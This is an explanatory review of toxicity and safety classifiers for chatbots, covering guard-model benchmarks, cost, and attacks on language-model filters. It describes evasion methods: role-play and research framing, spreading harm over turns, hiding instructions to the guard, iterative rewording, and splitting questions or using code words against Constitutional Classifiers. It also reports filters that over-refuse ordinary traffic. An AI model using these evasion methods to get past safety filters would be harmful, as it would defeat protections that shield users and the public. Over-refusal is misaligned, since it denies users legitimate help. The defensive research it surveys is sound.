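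As in long conversations, more checks mean more false alarms. A guard that wrongly flagged 0.1% of tokens would raise at least one false alarm in 26% of harmless 300-token replies if its errors were independent. Errors on neighbouring tokens are related, but a streaming guard still needs a rule for ignoring brief flags. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses such a rule in StreamGuard, which is trained to predict whether a reply will become harmful. Its developers had a chatbot complete unfinished replies in several ways and used Qwen3Guard to score the results. StreamGuard can therefore learn to stop a reply before the harmful part appears, but it also learns to repeat Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

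### Are large guards better than small classifiers?

The table compares F1 scores on ToxicChat. They come from several papers whose settings differ, so small gaps mean little.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat (2023) | 0.1 billion | 72.1 |
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | 61.6 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 7 billion | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | 27 billion | 72.9 |
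| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 12 billion | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode (2025) | 8 billion | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (2025) | 21 billion | 79.9 |

A small classifier trained on about 5,000 prompts from the same source as the test did as well as the guard models of 2024. Later guard models, except Llama Guard 4, did clearly better. OpenAI advises that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat its gpt-oss-safeguard, and may be worth the effort for complex risks. A guard model is most useful to a developer who has few labelled messages or whose policy keeps changing.

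The leading guards now have very close overall scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 84.91 for its own LLaDA-Guard, 84.83 for WildGuard (2024), 83.23 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard and 82.75 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard compares how well it can reconstruct a message when it assumes the message is safe and when it assumes the message is unsafe.

The models differ more in false alarms and in the quality of their scores. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". LLaDA-Guard did substantially better on these prompts, and its scores were closer to the correct labels by two measures. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the label, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe. The squared difference is 0.36 for a harmless message with a score of 0.6, and 0.98 for one with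 a score of 0.99. Both count as the same mistake in F1 if the threshold is 0.5, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to send uncertain cases to a person.

### Delay and cost

A guard that reasons is slower because it generates many more tokens. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured the speed of several guards on one GPU and their average F1 on five tests.

| Guard | Tokens written | Time per prompt | F1 |
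|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23 | 6.5 ms | 0.804 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 4 | 7.4 ms | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 137 | 24.7 ms | 0.807 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion parameters | 286 | 31.6 ms | 0.804 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 1 | 53.2 ms | 0.709 |

GuardReasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b wrote the most, but the first only matched WildGuard's F1 and the second beat it by just 0.003. These guards also differ in their base models and training data, though. When the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in different ways, a version that wrote 18 tokens scored 0.791, while one that had learned to write longer reasoning through reinforcement learning scored 0.836 but took about five times as long.

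These times are averages for a large batch of prompts processed together, so they are more useful for estimating hardware costs than how long a user will wait. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds for the same version of GuardReasoner, 25 times as long, probably because it measured the delay for individual prompts. RealGuard reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, which reduced the delay to 57 milliseconds and raised F1 on users' requests from 81.0 to 82.8.

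Hardware requirements also vary widely. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard fits on one H100, an expensive data-centre processor (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*). Shieldstral needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). Without a graphics processor, most guards take on the order of seconds per message (*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, 2026). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts the response time of Perspective, which was free, at 100 milliseconds.

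Some developers have returned to older methods for speed. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses a small transformer to turn each prompt into a vector, then classifies the vector with logistic regression or LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. The transformer takes 35 milliseconds and LightGBM about 2. Recall was above 94.7% with either method, but recall doesn't measure how many harmless prompts they flag.

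A developer can also combine the two approaches. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to find messages that may be relevant, then has Safety Reasoner examine those. Suppose the small classifier takes 10 milliseconds and passes on 5% of messages to a guard that takes 800. The average time is:

10 + 0.05 × 800 = 50 milliseconds

But the system blocks a message only if both models flag it. If the small classifier catches 95% of toxic messages and the guard catches 90% of those, the system catches only 85.5%. The first classifier therefore needs a low threshold, even if most of what it passes on is harmless. Even with the computing power that two-stage filtering saves, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches.

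### Toxicity as one category among many

Perspective scored several kinds of rudeness and hostility separately. In most guard models, rudeness and hostility are a small part of the policy.

| Guard | Where toxicity belongs | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model (2022) | Hate; harassment | Sexual content, violence, self-harm |
| Llama Guard | Part of "violence and hate" | Crime, weapons, drugs, sexual content, self-harm |
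| WildGuard | "Harmful language", one of four groups | Privacy, misinformation, malicious uses |
| ShieldGemma | Hate; harassment; profanity | Sexual content, dangerous content, violence |
| Qwen3Guard | Part of "unethical acts" | Eight others, including copyright and politics |

Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category includes insults, threats, hate speech, defamation and extremism, so a developer can't tell from the label which of these it found. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small multilingual moderator with six categories, which has separate categories for insults and hateful content and divides hateful content by severity.

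As a result, a guard's average score can be a poor measure of how well it detects toxicity. Llama Guard 3, for example, has an average F1 of 79.4 over the Qwen team's seven tests, but it scores 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous prompts, and 53.8 on ToxicChat. A developer who mainly wants to stop a chatbot from insulting people would do better to compare guards on labelled messages from that chatbot's users.

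## 2023 to 2026: attacks on language-model filters and the defences

Guard models can often detect an abusive request even when it is politely worded, so attackers tend to disguise a message's purpose instead of its spelling. One common disguise is a respectable reason, such as research or staff training. Another is role-play, in which the user asks for the abuse as a fictional character's dialogue. Both are hard to classify because honest users make similar requests. A novelist may need dialogue for a bigoted character, and a moderator may need examples of abuse.

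An attacker can also spread the harm over several turns, so that no single message looks bad. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a defence against gradual harm for chatbots in settings such as therapy and schools. A second model checks the course of the conversation against written rules and can block a reply or request a new one.

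An attacker can also write a message containing instructions to the guard model. The model receives its own instructions and the message it is judging as one text, so it may follow part of the message as an instruction. BERT-based classifiers don't follow instructions, so they don't have this weakness.

### Published attacks and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones.

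The two sets are not directly comparable because about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guard that lets almost everything through therefore looks much better on the published set. The table's last two columns, calculated from Young's figures, leave out the harmless prompts. The table gives ranges because the results don't show how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard judged correctly.

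| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 was about equally poor at catching both kinds of attack, so the 26-point drop in its accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts but could not prove it.

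The new prompts may also make the guards look worse than they are. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, a guard could reasonably allow one published prompt that is only a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information).

Two guard models sometimes answered the request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's did this in 13.6% of its responses and one of IBM's in 11.1%, probably because both started out as general chat models. A safety layer should therefore treat anything other than a clear verdict as an error.

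### When the attacker can keep trying

A test with a fixed set of attacks measures how many of those attacks a filter blocks, but a real attacker can change a blocked message and try again. Suppose a message scores 0.92 for toxicity and the threshold for blocking is 0.5. The attacker tries ten rewordings, keeps the one that scores 0.81, rewords it, and continues until a version scores 0.48. A fixed test would contain only the first message and count it as a success for the filter.

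Even without learning anything, an attacker benefits from repetition. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks which disguised the text in preset ways succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. If attempts at that rate were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

Attacks that adapted to the models' answers did far better than preset ones. The study tested chatbots, not separate guards, but the same reasoning applies to guards.

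Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

Four of the defences were separate filters, designed mainly to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in a text that a language model will read. A program proposed attacks, tested them and repeatedly varied the best ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so the filters could not have caught them without flagging many more innocent messages.

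The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded at every task. People were therefore still worth including in a test, although the comparison favours them because it sets one program against the combined results of hundreds of people.

These attackers' program could see each filter's confidence score, which most users cannot. An operator can slow this kind of search by hiding the scores and limiting the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against casual attackers, but not as the only protection.

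### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested the filters that stop its Claude models from helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons against people who could try repeatedly to get past them. Like toxicity classifiers, these filters check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how the company trained the classifiers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers about each subject. The developers use programs to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known attacks. Another language model generates further attacks. The developers train the classifiers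 on all of these examples and many ordinary harmless messages. If the rules change, they can generate new examples without waiting for people to label them.

One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks Claude's reply. The second gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as a score exceeds the threshold. Since a stopped reply can't resume, what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on the highest score from the start would be unstable, because only one token in each reply would affect the classifier's weights. The training therefore moves gradually from the latest score to the highest:

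training score = (1 − ω) × latest score + ω × highest score so far

ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the first three tokens score 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the training score for the third token is 0.3 when ω is 0, 0.5 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict for real use.

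With an improved version of the classifiers, 4.4% of a set of automatically generated attacks on Claude succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

The company then invited the public to attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, for about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, despite the low success rate of attacks on the automatic test. The demonstration was in some ways easier to attack than a real system, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

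### Reading the reply with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the separate checks. Attackers could split a forbidden question into pieces and scatter them through a longer text, so that the prompt looked harmless. They could also get Claude to reply in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

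The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then reads the prompt and reply together as Claude writes the reply. Adding the reply had barely helped on ToxicChat, where the prompts were opening requests that usually made sense on their own. It should help more when an attacker has split the meaning between prompt and reply.

The table compares the older design with three newer ones. A serious failure is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table gives the amount of computation relative to the older design.

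| Design | Serious failures | Attack queries | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per query as the separate checks, but the numbers are small. The two designs had 15 failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both were equally secure, each failure would have a 24.5% chance of belonging to the exchange classifier. The chance that it would have two or fewer of the 15 is:

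0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ = 0.25

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two failures. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The designs also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

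The later systems somewhat strengthen the case for reading the prompt and reply together. All three newer designs do this, and they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries in total. By the same method, a split at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, the underlying models, half of the questions and the rewards also changed between tests, so reading both sides may not explain the whole improvement.

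Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it refused only 0.073% of ordinary queries. Much of the drop therefore came from changes other than the new design, such as better calibration.

### Making the check cheaper

The final system needs much less computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. As a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers for every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results, much as an SVM does with word counts. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

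Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word doesn't count as harm. It also gives the most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of any reply that later became harmful.

The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores, before converting the result to a probability:

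final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35, which corresponds to a 41% probability of harm. The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. But a probe needs access to the chatbot's internal numbers, so a developer who rents a chatbot from another company usually can't add one.

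Anthropic estimates that the final system costs about 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for this system. Experts outside the programme found some for the previous, two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How much of this applies to toxicity

Constitutional Classifiers target dangerous instructions, so the evidence applies only partly to toxicity. Developers of toxicity filters could still generate examples from written rules about abuse, and a classifier that reads both sides of the conversation could tell whether "I agree with you" endorses a recipe or a racist remark.

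A toxicity filter built in the same way would probably fail more often, both by missing abuse and by blocking harmless messages. An attacker who wants weapons instructions needs long, accurate answers to several questions, and disguise can make those answers worse. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one kind of disguise and to 49% with another. An insult needs only one sentence and no scientific accuracy. A rule about purifying a restricted chemical is also easier to write than one that separates an insult from a joke between friends.

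Robustness tests made for toxic language cover fewer kinds of attack. Kang and colleagues' test has 1,294 comments for each of its nine disguises, but six of the disguises only change spelling, and none uses role-play or a conversation of several turns. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to make a chatbot's output less toxic. It reports a safety rate of 98.5% on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, but warns that this may overstate the method's performance against realistic attacks. The method was also less reliable against implied hatred than open hatred.

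### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Testing can expose a guard's failures, but it can't rule out untried attacks. So in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a mathematical guarantee that a guard would flag every message in a defined region.

Because small changes in wording can reverse a message's meaning, the researchers defined the region using the list of numbers that represents a message just before the guard's final layer, rather than by similarity to a given message. They collected these lists for 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen and drew a box around them, with a lowest and highest value in each direction.

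The final layer calculates a weighted sum z, which it converts to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A higher z always gives a higher score, so it is enough to check the corner of the box where z is lowest:

lowest z = sum of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is a weight, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the box, and b is a constant. If this corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

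For example, suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is 0. The first number ranges from 0.5 to 2 in the toxic texts, and the second from 0 to 1.5. The lowest z is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the guard fails, even if no real message comes near that combination of values.

Kezins and colleagues applied the method to three guards they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. All three failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones around clusters of texts. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so empty corners were not the only cause. A box that contains such a text can't pass, so for the single large box, running the guard on the 10,000 texts would have predicted the result.

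The low scores show the limits of a small test. The Llama guard had caught all 100 toxic messages in an ordinary test, but it gave one of the 10,000 a score of 0.003.

A guard that passed would still have only a narrow guarantee, because the proof covers the final layer and not the rest of the network, which maps each message to a point. An attacker could therefore look for toxic wording that the network maps to a point outside the box. This might not be difficult with the Llama guard, since a single box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

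The researchers also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic texts and calculated that 90% of it scored above the threshold for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its figure to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test messages. These percentages apply to toxic messages drawn at random from the fitted distribution, whereas an attacker would search for the ones that get through.

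### A guard that collects new attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps updating its collection of known attacks. One language-model agent compares each prompt with this collection and with summaries of research on attack methods. A second agent compares the chatbot's reply with replies that earlier attacks produced. If the first agent misses an attack and the second catches it, the system adds the prompt to its collection. It also regularly searches the web for new material.

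The first agent started with an empty collection, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned fastest when attacks reused the same template, and much more slowly when a program kept rewriting them.

With a full collection, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of attacks on one chatbot and flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% of the attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts were attacks, GuardrailAgent would catch 939 and flag about 1,580 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 would catch 720 and flag about 100. GuardrailAgent took 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 to check the reply, at a total cost of about $0.009, which is slow and expensive for a chatbot with millions of users.

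Chang and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptive attack, and neither reliably defeated the system. One added instructions aimed at the guard, and the other replaced words with synonyms so that a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Chang and colleagues did not report a test in which an attacker tried to corrupt the collection of stored prompts. If an attacker could find harmless prompts whose replies the second agent wrongly flagged, the system would store those prompts as attacks and might start blocking ordinary users who wrote something similar.

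## 2018 to 2026: biased labels, disagreement and the closing of Perspective

A filter can block ordinary users even when nobody is attacking it. If many of the training comments containing the word "gay" are insults, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and flag someone who writes "I am a gay man".

Researchers at Jigsaw noticed this in early classifiers that they had trained on Wikipedia comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 100,000 training comments would divide like this:

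| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 | 57.6% |
| Without "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 | 9.4% |
| Total | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 | 9.6% |

The odds that a comment is toxic are about 13 times as high if it contains the word "gay". A neural network could learn that the insult lies in the surrounding words, but it has only 212 harmless comments with "gay" to learn this from. Even if every label is correct, the network may learn to treat the word as always toxic, because doing so adds few mistakes in training.

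### Adding harmless examples

As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing overrepresented identity terms. They assumed that the passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they also balanced the examples by length. As a control, they trained another set of models with 4,620 random passages.

They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", with a different identity term in the blank each time. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate (FPR) with the rate for all the sentences, then added up the differences:

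false positive gap = sum of |FPR − FPRₜ|

They calculated a false negative gap in the same way. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

| Training data | False positive gap | False negative gap | Ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With identity-term passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

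The false positive gap fell by 29%. With about 50 terms, one model's gap could be at most about 50, so the figures probably add up the ten models that the researchers trained for each row. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. This was a real improvement, but most of the gap remained, and the test sentences were much simpler than real messages.

The last column barely changed, which means that the remedy hardly reduced overall quality, but also that an ordinary test would not have revealed the bias. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages overall could be flagging 15% of those from 5% of users and 2.4% of those from everyone else.

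Bias is hard to measure because a classifier can rank comments perfectly within each group and still treat the groups differently. Suppose it gives harmless comments about gay people a score of 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while other comments score 0.1 if harmless and 0.5 if toxic. Any threshold low enough to catch the other toxic comments also flags every harmless comment about gay people. Dixon and colleagues proposed a measure called pinned AUC, which detects this kind of error by mixing each group's comments with a sample of all comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw showed that the measure can miss bias if the groups contain different shares of toxic comments. They developed replacements in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), with a test set of real comments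 instead of templates.

Perspective had the same problem. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list toxicity scores from August 2017, when "I am a man" scored 0.20, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a black man" 0.80 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. Jigsaw later gave harmless comments with identity terms more weight in training. By 2020, the scores for such sentences had improved, but Jiang and Vosoughi still found false positives in common kinds of message.

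### When the labels are biased too

Extra examples help only if people label them correctly, and raters often misjudge unfamiliar dialects. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but it gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in this dialect, a score of 95%.

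The researchers used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, and trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets. One was the 2017 dataset that separates hate speech from offensive language. Among tweets that its raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. On the other collection, the classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of tweets in these two groups, respectively, as abusive.

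The first classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. Most of those tweets were labelled "offensive", and the classifier was usually right because it nearly always predicted that label for them. The way the tweets were collected may partly explain this, since a search for listed hateful terms also picks up tweets that use them in a friendly way.

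Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. On average, it rated tweets by African American authors as 20.0% likely to be offensive, and tweets by white authors as 13.5% likely. The comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, as the researchers acknowledge. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

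Sap and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by asking crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect or prompted to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
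| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Workers given one extra piece of information gave between a seventh and a third fewer "yes" answers, although the effect of dialect on the second question was not statistically significant. Some workers may have avoided answering "yes" so as not to seem prejudiced. The experiment measured only the labels, so it's unclear how much a classifier trained on the new ones would improve.

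### What the raters believe

Raters' answers depend on their own beliefs as well as on what they know about the author. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, and raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find these less offensive (r = −0.51). Differences in those beliefs statistically account for about a quarter of the variation between raters (r² = 0.26). Raters who thought hate speech does serious harm tended to give higher offensiveness ratings (r = 0.45).

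Ratings differed less by race than by belief. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59. A racially mixed group of raters may therefore still hold a narrow range of opinions.

The study also found that people with more racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white raters did not differ significantly on these posts. If that holds beyond the five posts tested, hiring more Black raters would not be enough to remove dialect bias from the labels.

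A classifier can learn the opinions of the people who labelled its data. On posts with anti-Black content, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people low in racist beliefs (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot study.

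### Chatbot conversations and a hundred raters

Most toxicity datasets have three to five raters per message, too few to separate a real division of opinion from a careless answer. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings of each reply.

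Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that rater's judgment of the reply "unsafe". By this rule, 33% of all judgments were "unsafe", just over 60% "safe" and 6% "unsure". If a rater answered "yes" by mistake to 1% of the questions, the rule would label about 15% of harmless replies unsafe.

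An in-house safety expert also labelled each reply, and a panel of five checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority opinion for 34% of the conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4%, only the crowd's was. The experts wrote the company's safety guidelines, so they may have recognised breaches that ordinary users didn't know or care about. A filter trained on the experts' labels would block many replies that most raters accepted.

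A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations and raters from India as well as the United States. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models can predict people's answers, reproduces one of these conversations. A user says they are fine, and the bot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. The reply could be considerate or passive-aggressive, and more careful labelling would not settle which.

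Aroyo and colleagues compared groups of raters, but the results depend on the measure used. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure, and white raters did by two others. Each of the main racial groups had only 21 to 25 people. The researchers also say they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes.

### One label or many

Suppose 40% of people would find a reply offensive. With three randomly chosen raters, the chance that at least two of them object is:

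3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

The majority label is then "offensive" about one time in three, depending on who rated the reply. With 104 raters, the chance falls to about 1.5%. This makes the label stable, but the dataset no longer shows that two people in five objected.

Critics of majority voting think this loss is a serious injustice, because the people outvoted may be the ones the message insults. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that the vote typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) also object in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority voting can give the classifier contradictory labels to learn from, even when each rater is consistent. If different people rate two messages that contain the same phrase, the majority may call one hateful and the other harmless.

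Their alternative is a version of BERT with a separate final layer for each rater. The layers share the rest of the network, so the classifier can learn from everyone's labels while predicting each person's opinion. It then takes a vote among these predictions. On seven tasks, including hate speech detection, this did as well as or better than training on majority labels. The predicted votes also matched actual disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. When the vote is close, such as 10 of 18 simulated raters objecting to a message, the system can send the message to a person.

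This works best when a few raters each label many posts. In the hate speech data, 18 people labelled about 4,800 posts each. If hundreds of people rated only ten messages each, each layer would have almost nothing to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree, which would need fewer labels per person.

Keeping disagreement among raters may also make a chatbot less toxic. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports that keeping it reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did.

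A single label does have practical advantages. A filter must either show a reply or block it, and users can reasonably expect it to treat the same reply the same way each time. Voting among raters also removes some careless mistakes. Few projects can afford to measure the spread of opinion properly, which takes dozens of raters per message, recruited from the population the filter is meant to serve.

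Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that there are two legitimate ways to label subjective data and that they should not be mixed. Researchers who want to know what people think should ask raters for their personal opinions and keep them all, while a company that has to enforce a policy should write detailed rules and train raters to follow them. Many datasets follow neither approach, and their labels combine partly explained rules with the raters' own views.

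To show the difference, they gave 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, allows for agreement by chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition made no difference, so people probably relied on their own opinions. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, and developers can use what remains to find unclear rules. However, 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently, so high agreement doesn't make the rules fair.

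Röttger and colleagues' distinction seems right to me for research datasets, but a chatbot's developer needs both kinds of information.

Rules determine what the filter blocks, and the spread of opinion shows how many users would object to the rules. Even with a record of that spread, if 30% of raters find a reply offensive, someone has to decide whether that is enough to block it and whether the objections of the people it insults should count for more.

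### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the service that did most to establish a single toxicity score, closes on 31 December 2026. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw is not helping users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers, 61 tested language models, 50 measured toxicity in online discussions, 29 dealt with filtering training data, and 18 were critiques.

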